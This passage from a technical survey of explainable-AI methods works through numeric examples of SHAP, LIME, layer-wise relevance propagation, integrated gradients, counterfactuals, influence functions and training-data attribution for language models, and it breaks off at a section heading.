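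φi = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over all sets of features that do not include i. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

Twenty features already give more than a million sets, so exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of faster algorithms. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values. KernelSHAP works for any model. It uses weighted regression to approximate v(S) by a constant plus the scores of the features in S, choosing the scores that fit best over many sets. The fit must be exact for the empty set and the full set, which enforces the sum rule.

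We can solve this regression by hand for the running example. The constant is v(∅) = 0 and the two scores must add up to 3, but v({1}) = 2 and v({2}) = 0 add up to only 2. The two single-feature sets have equal weight, so the best fit adds half of the missing 1 to each value, which again gives (2.5, 0.5). Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression always returns the exact Shapley values if it uses their weights and all the sets. In practice KernelSHAP samples some of the sets, so its scores are estimates.

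With a fixed baseline, Shapley values depend only on f at combinations of input and baseline values, which here are the four corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing x2^4 with x2^2 doesn't change f at any of these corners, so the scores remain (2.5, 0.5). Integrated gradients depends on the gradient along the diagonal, so its scores change to about (2.33, 0.67). The gradient at the input changes from (3, 4) to (3, 2), which reverses its ranking of the features.

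### Local linear surrogates

LIME explains f near x with a simple function g, the one that minimises

Σ_z πx(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g),

where z runs over the altered copies of x, πx(z) gives more weight to those close to x, and Ω(g) is the penalty for complexity. If g is linear, its coefficients are the relevance scores. They describe the linear function that best imitates f in the chosen neighbourhood.

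Suppose LIME uses equal weights and no penalty, and draws many points from the square in which both features lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The scores for the running example are then about (3.02, 4.02), close to the gradient. If the square extends from 0 to 2, the scores become (5.2, 6.4) for the same model and input, because f is much steeper where x2 is near 2. LIME also draws its samples at random, so two runs with the same settings can return different scores. Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, trace the instability of local surrogates mainly to how these methods generate the neighbourhood.

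For images and text, LIME usually switches parts of the input on and off instead of changing numerical values slightly. The parts may be words or superpixels (regions of neighbouring pixels). KernelSHAP is the special case of this procedure with Lundberg and Lee's weights and no complexity penalty, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods.

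### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Removal, KernelSHAP and LIME only need to call f, while the gradient methods also need its derivatives. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) applies to neural networks and requires access to their layers and the numbers inside them.

LRP first runs the network forwards and records the activation of each neuron, the number that the neuron passes on. It then treats the output as the relevance of the last neuron and sends it back, layer by layer, until it reaches the input features. Under the basic rule, neuron k with relevance Rk sends neuron j in the layer below the amount

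[ aj·wjk / Σ_i ai·wik ] · Rk,

where aj is the activation of j, wjk is the weight of the connection from j to k, and the sum covers all the neurons that feed into k. Each neuron adds up what it receives and divides it again in the same way. A neuron with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −1, for instance, computes 6 − 1 = 5. If its relevance is 10, it sends back 12 and −2. The total stays the same from layer to layer unless the network has bias terms (constants added at each neuron), which absorb some of it. Samek and colleagues compare this to the conservation of current in an electrical circuit.

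Researchers often modify the rule. For example, LRP-γ multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ before computing the shares, which favours positive contributions.

LRP's great advantage is speed, since it needs only one forward pass and one backward pass. On VGG-16, an image classifier, Samek and colleagues produced 204 explanations per second with LRP, 5.8 with integrated gradients and 2.4 with occlusion. LRP's scores are harder to interpret, because they come from a rule for dividing up the network's output and in general don't correspond to any particular change in the input. The running example has no LRP scores until someone builds a network that computes f, and the scores would then depend on which network they built.

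### Different questions, different baselines

With baseline (0, 0) where a method needs one, the scores for the running example are:

| Method | What the score measures | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | response to a tiny change in this feature alone | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Removal | fall in output when this feature alone returns to the baseline | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | part of the change due to this feature when all move together | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3 |
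| Shapley value | average change when features move one at a time, in every order | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| LIME, square from 0 to 2 | slope of the best-fitting linear function | 5.2 | 6.4 | 11.6 |

The gradient ranks x2 first, while removal, integrated gradients and the Shapley value rank x1 first. Both rankings are correct, because a small increase in x2 raises the output faster than a small increase in x1, but setting x1 to 0 lowers the output more than setting x2 to 0. The gradient is useful for deciding how to adjust the input slightly, but not for finding out what makes up the output of 3.

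The scores depend on the baseline as much as on the method. With baseline (0, 1), Shapley values and integrated gradients both give the scores (3, 0). The second feature scores 0 because it already has its baseline value, so it can't account for any of the difference in output. The baseline serves as the contrast in a why-question. For example, the question "Why is the output 3 here, when it is 18 at (1, 2)?" corresponds to the baseline (1, 2), which gives Shapley scores of (0, −15).

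Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the model's output. For image classifiers, they suggest a black image. But with that baseline, a black pixel always scores 0 under integrated gradients, which is a problem if the model has to detect dark spots on a scan. Using the average of the training data avoids this, but averaging many photographs produces a grey blur that resembles none of them. Another option is to draw many baselines from the training data and average the resulting scores. For the refused loan applicant, a typical approved customer would probably be a more useful baseline than an applicant with no income, no debt and no job.

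Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share such choices. That seems right, and it means that whoever publishes the scores needs to report the method and the baseline, since "Debt: −0.9" means little without them. However, if two programs compute the same score with the same settings and disagree, one of them has a bug or has used too few samples.

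### The axioms and which methods satisfy them

Faced with so many options, researchers have tried to narrow them down by stating axioms, properties that any reasonable score should have. The most common are:

- Sum rule: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Null feature: if f does not depend on a feature anywhere, the feature scores 0.
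- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes f, and they have equal values in x and equal values in x′, they receive the same score.
- Implementation invariance: two models that compute the same function receive the same scores, however differently their code or their layers work.

The sum rule makes the size of a score meaningful by making each score part of a definite total. It also rules out the gradient's failure on the flat function, since a feature that changes the output on its own must receive the whole change. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) illustrates linearity with an ensemble of voting models, in which each model's scores should have the same weight as its vote.

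| Method | Sum rule | Linearity | Null feature | Symmetry | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Removal of one feature | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley value, fixed baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LIME | not in general | without the penalty | approximately | if it samples both features alike | yes, for the same samples |
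| LRP | yes, without bias terms | depends on the rule | depends on the rule | not in general | not in general |

Most of these entries agree with Sarpong and Commey's comparison. Sarpong and Commey do not credit the gradient with symmetry, but it follows from the definition. If f(a, b) = f(b, a) for all a and b, the two derivatives are equal wherever a = b.

They also hold that LRP's standard rules satisfy implementation invariance, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) say that LRP violates it. A small example supports the critics. Network A has one neuron that adds x1 and x2. Network B computes 2·x1 and x1 in separate neurons, then subtracts the second from the first and adds x2. For non-negative inputs, both networks compute x1 + x2. At (1, 1), LRP-γ with γ = 1 gives A the scores (1, 1). In B, the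 rule doubles the positive contributions 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 but leaves the negative contribution at −1, so x1 receives three fifths of the output and x2 two fifths, or (1.2, 0.8). These scores also violate symmetry, because x1 and x2 play identical roles in the function.

Whether this counts against LRP is debatable. If "explaining the model" means explaining the function f, a score should not depend on how a programmer arranged the neurons. But someone who wants to know how this particular network reached its output may want the arrangement to matter.

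The axioms come with uniqueness theorems. These are correct, but each fixes the kind of method in advance, so they don't prove that one method is the right one, as people sometimes claim. Shapley proved that, for a given value function v, his value is the only one that satisfies the sum rule, linearity, symmetry and the null property. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that integrated gradients is the only symmetric method among those that follow a single path from baseline to input. They acknowledge that the Shapley value also qualifies if methods can average over several paths.

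Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x1 is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit and returns (1, 0). If the features move one at a time, the output stays at 0 until both have moved, so the Shapley value is (0.5, 0.5). They call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

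### Conditional or marginal expectations

SHAP rarely uses one fixed baseline. It usually averages over data for the features outside S, and there are two ways to do this. Günther and colleagues write them as

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ].

Here x_S stands for the known values of the features in S, and X_rest for random values of the others. The marginal version draws those random values from the whole dataset. The conditional version draws them only from cases that share the known values. With either version, the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output, which replaces the baseline output.

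The two versions agree if the features are independent. Suppose that x2 always equals x1 in the data, and that half the cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The average output of the running example is then 1.5, so the scores at (1, 1) must add up to 1.5. In the conditional version, knowing either feature reveals the other, and v({1}) = v({2}) = 3, so the scores are (0.75, 0.75). In the marginal version, v({1}) is the average of f(1, 0) and f(1, 1), or 2.5, and v({2}) is the average of f(0, 1) and f(1, 1), or 1.5, so the scores are (1.25, 0.25).

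Each version has a drawback. The marginal version evaluates f at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data, so a trained model's outputs there are extrapolations. The conditional version stays close to the data but violates the null-feature axiom. If f(x1, x2) = x1 and the data are the same as before, the conditional scores at (1, 1) are (0.25, 0.25), even though f ignores x2. The marginal scores are (0.5, 0).

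In the loan case, suppose f does not use how long applicants have been in their job, but long-serving employees tend to earn more. Conditional SHAP can give years in the job a positive score because they carry information about income. That score would mislead a developer who wants to know which features f uses, but not an analyst who wants to know which facts about an applicant predict f's output.

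Specialists disagree about which version should be standard. As Sarpong and Commey report, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal version for nearly all purposes, because they think the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the marginal one evaluates the model on implausible cases. KernelSHAP is marginal by default, while TreeSHAP offers a marginal option and one that approximates the conditional expectation. For a developer checking what f does with its inputs, the marginal version seems better, because it gives a score of 0 to any feature that f ignores.

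### How much the methods disagree in practice

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of the 25, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable as numbers. They counted it as a disagreement when methods gave different top features, a different order, or a different sign.

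Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the number of features in the top k of both explanations, divided by k. In the running example with k = 1, the gradient has an agreement of 0 with removal, integrated gradients and the Shapley value, and these three have an agreement of 1 with one another. In Krishna and colleagues' tests of six methods on four datasets, the methods often disagreed. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

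Explanations can also conflict on the direction of a feature's effect. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, trained a neural network to predict diabetes and applied four explainers to one positive prediction. The patient's body mass index counted against diabetes with SHAP but in favour of it with integrated gradients. A doctor who saw only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect that another explainer had given the opposite result.

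A more recent paper, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), compares SHAP's and LIME's overall rankings of the features in a credit-risk model. Eight features appear in both top tens, a feature agreement of 0.8, but the methods order them differently. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is 0.43, meaning that the methods order 20 of the 28 possible pairs the same way. With so few features, this much agreement could be chance (p = 0.18). LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns their home, is only eleventh for SHAP. Because τ covers only the eight shared features, it leaves this one out and probably understates the disagreement. This is a single comparison on one credit problem, but in this case the main reason a bank gave for its decisions would depend on which method it used.

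In the credit study, SHAP explanations of different models agreed with one another much better than SHAP agreed with LIME. Such agreement is not guaranteed, though. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses only SHAP to compare different kinds of model that make the same predictions, and looks for the reasons their explanations still disagree. Implementation invariance does not prevent this disagreement because it applies only to models that give the same output for every possible input. Two models can make the same predictions on all the available data and still differ on the artificial inputs that marginal SHAP feeds them.

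Preparing scores for comparison can also hide differences between methods. *AGOP-IxG* takes the absolute values of each method's scores and divides them by their total, so that they add up to 1. This makes rankings easier to compare but removes the signs. In the running example, the removal scores (3, 1) become (0.75, 0.25), which look like a proper division of the output.

### Scores for large language models

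A loan form has a fixed list of features, and f returns one number for it. A large language model takes a text of any length and returns another text, so researchers first have to decide what the features are and which number the scores should explain.

For a language model, the usual features are tokens, the words and fragments of words into which the model splits its input. The number being explained is commonly the log-probability of a fixed response, which is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it given the prompt. If deleting a token cuts that probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the token's removal score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.2, or about 1.39. A different response to the same prompt would give different scores. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores prompt tokens in this setting on six language models and compares its own method with removal, LIME,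 and gradient-based and Shapley-based scores.

Deleting a token may make a sentence ungrammatical or reverse its meaning, as when "not" is removed from "not guilty". ReAgent, another method in that comparison, therefore replaces the token with plausible alternatives and measures the change in the model's output. These alternatives serve as a baseline, which again has to be chosen, and what counts as plausible depends on how they are generated.

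Gradients need an extra step for text because a word can't be changed by a small amount. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and researchers take the gradient with respect to that vector. This gives one derivative per number, and they then have to reduce these to a single score per token. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses the length of the resulting vector in its version of integrated gradients. A length is never negative, so the score no longer shows whether a token raised or lowered the output, and the sum rule no longer holds.

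*Jacobian Scopes* also reports a problem with the path. The vectors between the baseline and the real prompt correspond to no text the model has ever processed. On these vectors, the model gives disproportionate attention to the first tokens, and integrated gradients concentrates its scores on them. In one example, this obscures the word "Columbia", which the paper considers decisive for the meaning. That judgement relies on a human reading of the sentence, and the comparison favours the paper's own method. The problem is still general, because the intermediate points on a straight line between two texts' vectors do not correspond to other texts.

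Shapley values are also hard to compute when the input has many features. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 2^1000 subsets, far too many to enumerate, and even sampling them requires many calls to a large model. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) narrows the task to finding which tokens in the supplied context support specific words in a response, such as a name or a year. It combines Shapley values with a search for similar cases in a precomputed store, and reports accuracy 11 to 23% better than earlier methods on four benchmarks. For open-ended text, however, Shapley values do not yet have a well-founded theory, according to *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025). *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) had to reshape its text inputs to use KernelSHAP, and used the results mainly for qualitative comparison.

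Some researchers score features inside the model instead of pieces of the input. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) assigns scores to the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a language model's internal activations as a long list of numbers (the latents), most of them zero. Researchers hope that each latent stands for a recognisable concept. The formulas for SHAP and integrated gradients stay the same, with latents in place of tokens. In these experiments, how closely the attribution methods agreed with one another did not track how well their scores matched the effects of changing the latents directly, so agreement among methods is weak evidence that their scores are correct.

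## Important instances: examples as explanations

Some explainers return a data point instead of scores. It may be a training example whose absence from training would have changed the output, a prototype (a known case that resembles the input), or a counterfactual (an altered input with a different output).

A very small model shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a learning algorithm fits a line through the origin, y = θx, to the training points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6) by least squares, which means choosing the θ with the smallest sum of squared errors. The result is

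θ = (1·1 + 2·2 + 3·6) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 23/14,

so the prediction at x = 2 is 3.286. Suppose also that an output of 3 or more counts as "high". The prototype for x = 2 is (2, 2), which has exactly the same input. The counterfactuals closest to x = 2 lie just below 1.826, where the output drops under 3. The most influential training example is (3, 6), because without it the line would run through the other two points and the prediction would be 2. Anyone who took (2, 2) for the example behind the high prediction would be badly wrong, since its label of 2 pulls the prediction down.

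### Counterfactuals: the nearest one or just any one

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discuss counterfactuals as a way for people to understand an automated decision, contest it, or get a different decision next time. Finding one is an optimisation problem. Let c(x) be the label that f gives to x. In Günther and colleagues' formulation, the task is to

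minimise ‖v‖ subject to c(x + v) ≠ c(x),

where v lists the change to each feature and ‖v‖ is its length. A stricter version lets only one feature change and minimises the size of that change.

The running example f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2^4 outputs 3 at (1, 1). If the label changes once the output reaches 4, changing it requires increasing x1 alone by 0.333 or x2 alone by 0.189. When both inputs may change, the nearest counterfactual is about (1.08, 1.14), at a distance of 0.163.

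Günther and colleagues call a solution to this problem a strong counterfactual, and any input with a different label a weak one. The point (1, 2), with an output of 18, is a weak counterfactual for (1, 1). Both kinds are correct about f, but only the strong one guarantees that every input less than 0.163 away from (1, 1) keeps its label. Even then, we learn little about f further away unless we know that f changes slowly. In practice, algorithms search locally, for instance by following the gradient until the label changes, and return whatever they find, so their counterfactuals are weak. If a bank tells a refused applicant that it would have approved her with £20,000 more income, she may well conclude that she needs £20,000, when £2,000 might have been enough.

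"Nearest" also depends on how the explainer measures distance. If income is in pounds and job tenure in years, one extra pound counts as much as one extra year. The nearest counterfactual may also be useless, such as the same application from a different postcode, so the bank has to specify which features can change. The explainer can also return several different counterfactuals and let the applicant choose. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Software Development Lifecycle* (Arora, Girija and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2020 method by Mothilal and colleagues that does this.

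### Prototypes and the limits of resemblance

A prototype explains a prediction by analogy, showing a similar case and its outcome. Some models actually make their predictions from similar cases. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the most common label among the k training examples closest to it, so those examples fully account for the output. Arora and colleagues call such models inherently example-based.

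For other models, resemblance can be misleading. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, compared two image classifiers, a support vector machine, which here relied on the distance between images, and a neural network called Inception. Both correctly recognised a photograph of a fish. Training images far from the photograph in pixel distance had almost no influence on the support vector machine's prediction. Pixel distance mattered much less to influence in Inception, and some of the training images that most helped it to recognise the fish were pictures of dogs. An explainer that picks the training image with the most similar pixels would return the same prototype for both models, because its choice doesn't depend on f.

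### Influence functions

Knowing which training examples influenced a prediction can reveal faults that are hard to find in the model itself. Koh and Liang trained a model on the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had been readmitted. The researchers removed 20 of the 21 who had not, so that 3 of the remaining 4 were readmissions, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The fault was hard to find from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger one than the feature marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang estimated how much each training record influenced the prediction for one misclassified child, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next record.

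The obvious way to measure a record's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the predictions. Doing this for each of 20,000 records takes 20,000 retrainings. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the result without retraining.

The derivation treats removal as a change in weight. Let L(z, θ) be the loss of the model with parameters θ on training example z, and let R(θ) be the average loss over all n examples. Training finds the θ that minimises R, so the gradient ∇R(θ) is zero there. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. The new parameters θ_ε minimise R + ε·L(z, ·), so they satisfy

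∇R(θ_ε) + ε·∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0.

Write Δ for the difference θ_ε − θ. If ε is small, so is Δ, and we can replace ∇R(θ_ε) by its first-order approximation ∇R(θ) + H·Δ. Here H is the Hessian of R, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ. Since ∇R(θ) = 0, and since terms containing ε·Δ are negligible, this leaves H·Δ + ε·∇L(z, θ) = 0, or

Δ = −ε · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

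Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n. The prediction at x changes by approximately the gradient of f(x) with respect to the parameters, multiplied by Δ:

change in f(x) ≈ (1/n) · ∇_θ f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Koh and Liang mostly apply the same formula to the loss on a test example instead of the prediction. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) is large if the model fits z badly, which is why outliers and mislabelled examples often have a large influence. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other examples, so removing z has little effect if they strongly constrain the parameters in the direction of z's gradient.

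For a model with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, which makes it too large to invert directly. Koh and Liang instead compute the product of H⁻¹ and the test example's gradient by an iterative method that never writes out H. They do this once per test example, and then each training example requires only its own gradient and a dot product with the result.

### A worked example

For the line y = θx, take the loss on a training point (x, y) to be half the squared error, (θx − y)²/2. Its gradient is (θx − y)·x and its second derivative is x², so H is the average of 1, 4 and 9, or 14/3. The prediction at x = 2 is 2θ, which has derivative 2 with respect to θ. The influence estimate for each training point is therefore

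(1/3) · 2 · (3/14) · (θx − y)·x = (θx − y)·x / 7.

At (3, 6), the model predicts 69/14, which is 15/14 too low. The gradient is −45/14 and the estimate is −0.459.

| Removed point | θ after refitting | Actual change at x = 2 | Influence estimate | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 22/13 | +0.099 | +0.092 | 1/14 |
| (2, 2) | 19/10 | +0.514 | +0.367 | 4/14 |
| (3, 6) | 1 | −1.286 | −0.459 | 9/14 |

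The estimates have the right signs and the right order, but the one for (3, 6) is far too small because the formula uses the curvature of the loss with all three points present. That curvature is proportional to the sum of the squared inputs, which falls from 14 to 5 when (3, 6) is removed. The actual change is therefore 14/5 = 2.8 times the estimate.

This holds for linear regression in general. A point's leverage h measures its weight in the fit. For a line through the origin, h is the point's squared input divided by the sum of all squared inputs. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that the exact effect of removing a point is the influence estimate divided by 1 − h. The estimate is therefore always too small, especially for high-leverage points. They construct a dataset in which this underestimation makes the influence function rank the wrong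 point first.

The leverages in a linear regression add up to the number of parameters, so their average is small when examples greatly outnumber parameters. This fits a classical result, which *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) recounts, that the effects of leaving out single points converge to the influence function as the amount of data grows. When the numbers of examples and parameters are comparable, the error can be serious. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply the 1/(1 − h) correction to logistic regression, using a generalised leverage. In five image, text and sound classification tasks, they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The corrected estimates nearly always matched the effect of refitting, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. However, the models were linear classifiers on fixed features,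 several of them taken from neural networks, so the results don't show that the correction works for training a whole network.

Neural networks also violate the derivation's assumptions that the loss is strictly convex (has a single lowest point) and that the parameters have reached that minimum. Koh and Liang tested how much this matters on a small convolutional image classifier with 2,616 parameters, whose training had not converged. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86. They measured the actual changes by continuing training from the existing parameters, which is a less demanding test than retraining from scratch.

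Adding up individual effects can also give the wrong answer for a group. Removing (2, 2) alone raises the prediction by 0.514. But once (3, 6) is removed, the line passes through (2, 2), so removing that point too changes nothing. When points are duplicated, the sum can be too small. If the training set contained every point twice, θ would still be 23/14. Removing one copy of (3, 6) would lower the prediction by only 0.338, but removing both would lower it by 1.286, or 3.8 times as much. Hu and colleagues prove that for identical copies in a linear regression, the joint effect always exceeds the sum of the individual ones.

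### Why the model and the input are not enough

The influence formula uses training examples and their loss, neither of which is an input to E(f, x). No formula can compute influence from f and x alone, because different training sets can produce the same f. For example, fitting the same kind of line to the single point (14, 23) by least squares gives θ = 14·23/14² = 23/14, so f is the same function as before.

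Suppose some explainer E(f, x) always returned the most influential training example. At x = 2 it would have to return (3, 6) if f came from the three original points, and (14, 23) if f came from the single point. But E is a function, so it returns the same answer whenever f and x are the same, and that answer is wrong for at least one of the two training sets. Access to the model's parameters doesn't help, because θ is also the same for both training sets.

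The dataset alone is not enough either. A learning algorithm that ignored its data and always returned 23/14 would produce the same f from the same three points, and removing any of them would not change f. An explainer that returns influential examples therefore needs the form E(f, x, D, A), where D is the training set and A is the learning algorithm. Günther and colleagues take f as given and leave out the learning step, which excludes explanations of this kind.

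A large language model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training text, so f may contain strong clues about D. The proof still holds, because even if we know that a document was in the training data, we don't know what the model would have done without it. The model may have learned the same thing from other documents.

A counterfactual needs only f and x, since calling f on the altered input shows whether the label changes. Prototypes also require a collection of cases to choose from, but not the algorithm that trained the model. Arora and colleagues list the inputs of example-based explanations as the data point, the trained model and the training data. Those inputs are enough to find similar cases but not influential ones, which also require the training algorithm.

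### Training-data attribution for large models

Training-data attribution is the task of scoring training examples by their effect on a model's behaviour. To define this task, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives each training example i a weight w_i, which is 1 if the example is in the training set and 0 if it is not. The learning algorithm A turns the list of weights w into a trained model, and a measurement φ, such as the model's loss on one test example, turns the model into a number. The function to predict is F(w) = φ(A(w)), and the influence function is its gradient when every weight is 1.

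This gradient has no simple formula for a neural network. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes it exactly by starting from the final parameters and the measurement and working backwards through the whole training run. At each training step, it records how much each example in that step contributed. An example's score is the sum of its contributions over all steps. Other methods use approximations to reduce computation. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each, while EK-FAC and TrackStar use only one saved version of the model and an approximate Hessian.

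The usual check is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data, all the same size. For each subset, they add up its members' attribution scores to predict the model's output. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over many test examples. It is 1 if the method ranks the subsets correctly and about 0 if it does no better than chance. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), for example, uses 100 subsets, each containing half of the data.

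Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods in this way in *Bergson*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times, and averaged the results over 50 test passages.

| Method | What it differentiates | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | the whole training run, exactly | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | the training run in a few segments | 0.387 |
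| EK-FAC | one saved model, approximate Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | one saved model, compressed gradients | 0.184 |

Ilyas and Engstrom had found a similar gap. When they removed a random 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, while existing methods scored about 0.25. They also tested Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters. MAGIC scored 0.97 on Gemma, and existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed, because a gradient describes only small changes.

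MAGIC is accurate, but each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, whereas the computation EK-FAC needs hardly rises with the number of test examples. MAGIC also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, which many standard procedures do not, and it needs the intermediate states of the training run. As Quirke and colleagues note, developers of open models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final version, so outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE only on fine-tuning they do themselves.

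The scores need some care. A rank correlation ignores the size of the effects. The influence estimates in the worked example would score a perfect 1 on the three two-point subsets, even though one of them is too small by a factor of 2.8. Training is also random, because the starting parameters and the order of the data vary from run to run. Ilyas and Engstrom fix both, so that MAGIC explains one specific model. Most other methods predict the average over many runs, and random variation then lowers their measured scores. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that with R retrainings per subset, the ordinary correlation shrinks by a factor of

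1 / √(1 + λ/R),

where λ is the variance due to random training divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. For a common image-classification test, they estimate a typical λ of 3.43. Even a perfect method would then reach only about 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with five. On language-model tasks λ is much smaller, at 0.19 and 0.39, so there the noise explains little of the poor results. Vary and colleagues also provide a correction that gives equally accurate estimates of the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

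A more basic limitation is that the score adds up individual contributions. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, where the model succeeds if it is trained on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the predicted output for any two groups is 1/2. But the model succeeds with groups 1 and 3 and fails with groups 1 and 2. No set of individual scores adds up to the correct output for every pair.

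### Checks without hundreds of retrainings

Retraining a very large model hundreds of times is impractical, so researchers also test whether attribution methods find the documents that taught a model a known fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, on invented facts that it could not have learned elsewhere. If N documents teach a fact, they measure what share of those documents are among the N that the attribution method scores highest.

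In one of their two tasks, the model learned new functions that always return the same value. With one document per fact, TRAK, a method based on compressed gradients, found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10% of them, and EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model, did well throughout.

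Part of the drop with repetition is to be expected, because if 50 documents teach the same fact, removing one probably changes very little, just as removing one of two copies of (3, 6) does. Finding documents that state a fact is a different task from estimating the effect of removing them, and keyword search succeeds at the first without any information about f.

However, Yu and colleagues did find a real weakness in the standard training loss. It gives each word a gradient proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to that word. Once the model has learned a fact well, p is close to 1 and the words that state the fact have almost no gradient. They therefore used a loss without this factor, and scored each document only by its highest-scoring words. In a test with 50 documents per fact and the misleading documents included, these two changes raised the share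 found by a simple gradient method from 1% to 100%. The new loss also improved results on an existing benchmark that does involve retraining, by a factor of up to 4.9.

Rewording the question can also make these methods less reliable. *DataDignity* (2026) tested models with eight billion parameters and found that search methods that worked on plain prompts often failed when the prompt was indirect or contained noise. The paper's own trained scoring model performed much better on those prompts.

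A causal test that takes less compute is to remove the highest-scoring data once and retrain. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on text about biology and used MAGIC to score each token for its effect on a biosecurity test. Removing the top 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This is good evidence that the highest-scoring tokens mattered as a group, but it doesn't test the score of any single token.

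## Internal dynamics: explaining how the output is computed

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) separates the question of what a trained model has learned to do from the question of how it does it. The first concerns the properties of the map from inputs to outputs. For example, an image classifier may be insensitive to rotation, and anyone who can call f can check this by comparing its labels for rotated and unrotated images. The second concerns the mechanisms inside the model that give the map these properties. The paper concentrates on the first question, which counterfactuals and most relevance scores also address. Answering the second requires describing the model's internal dynamics, which are the intermediate states between input and output and how each produces the next.

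### Two programs for one function

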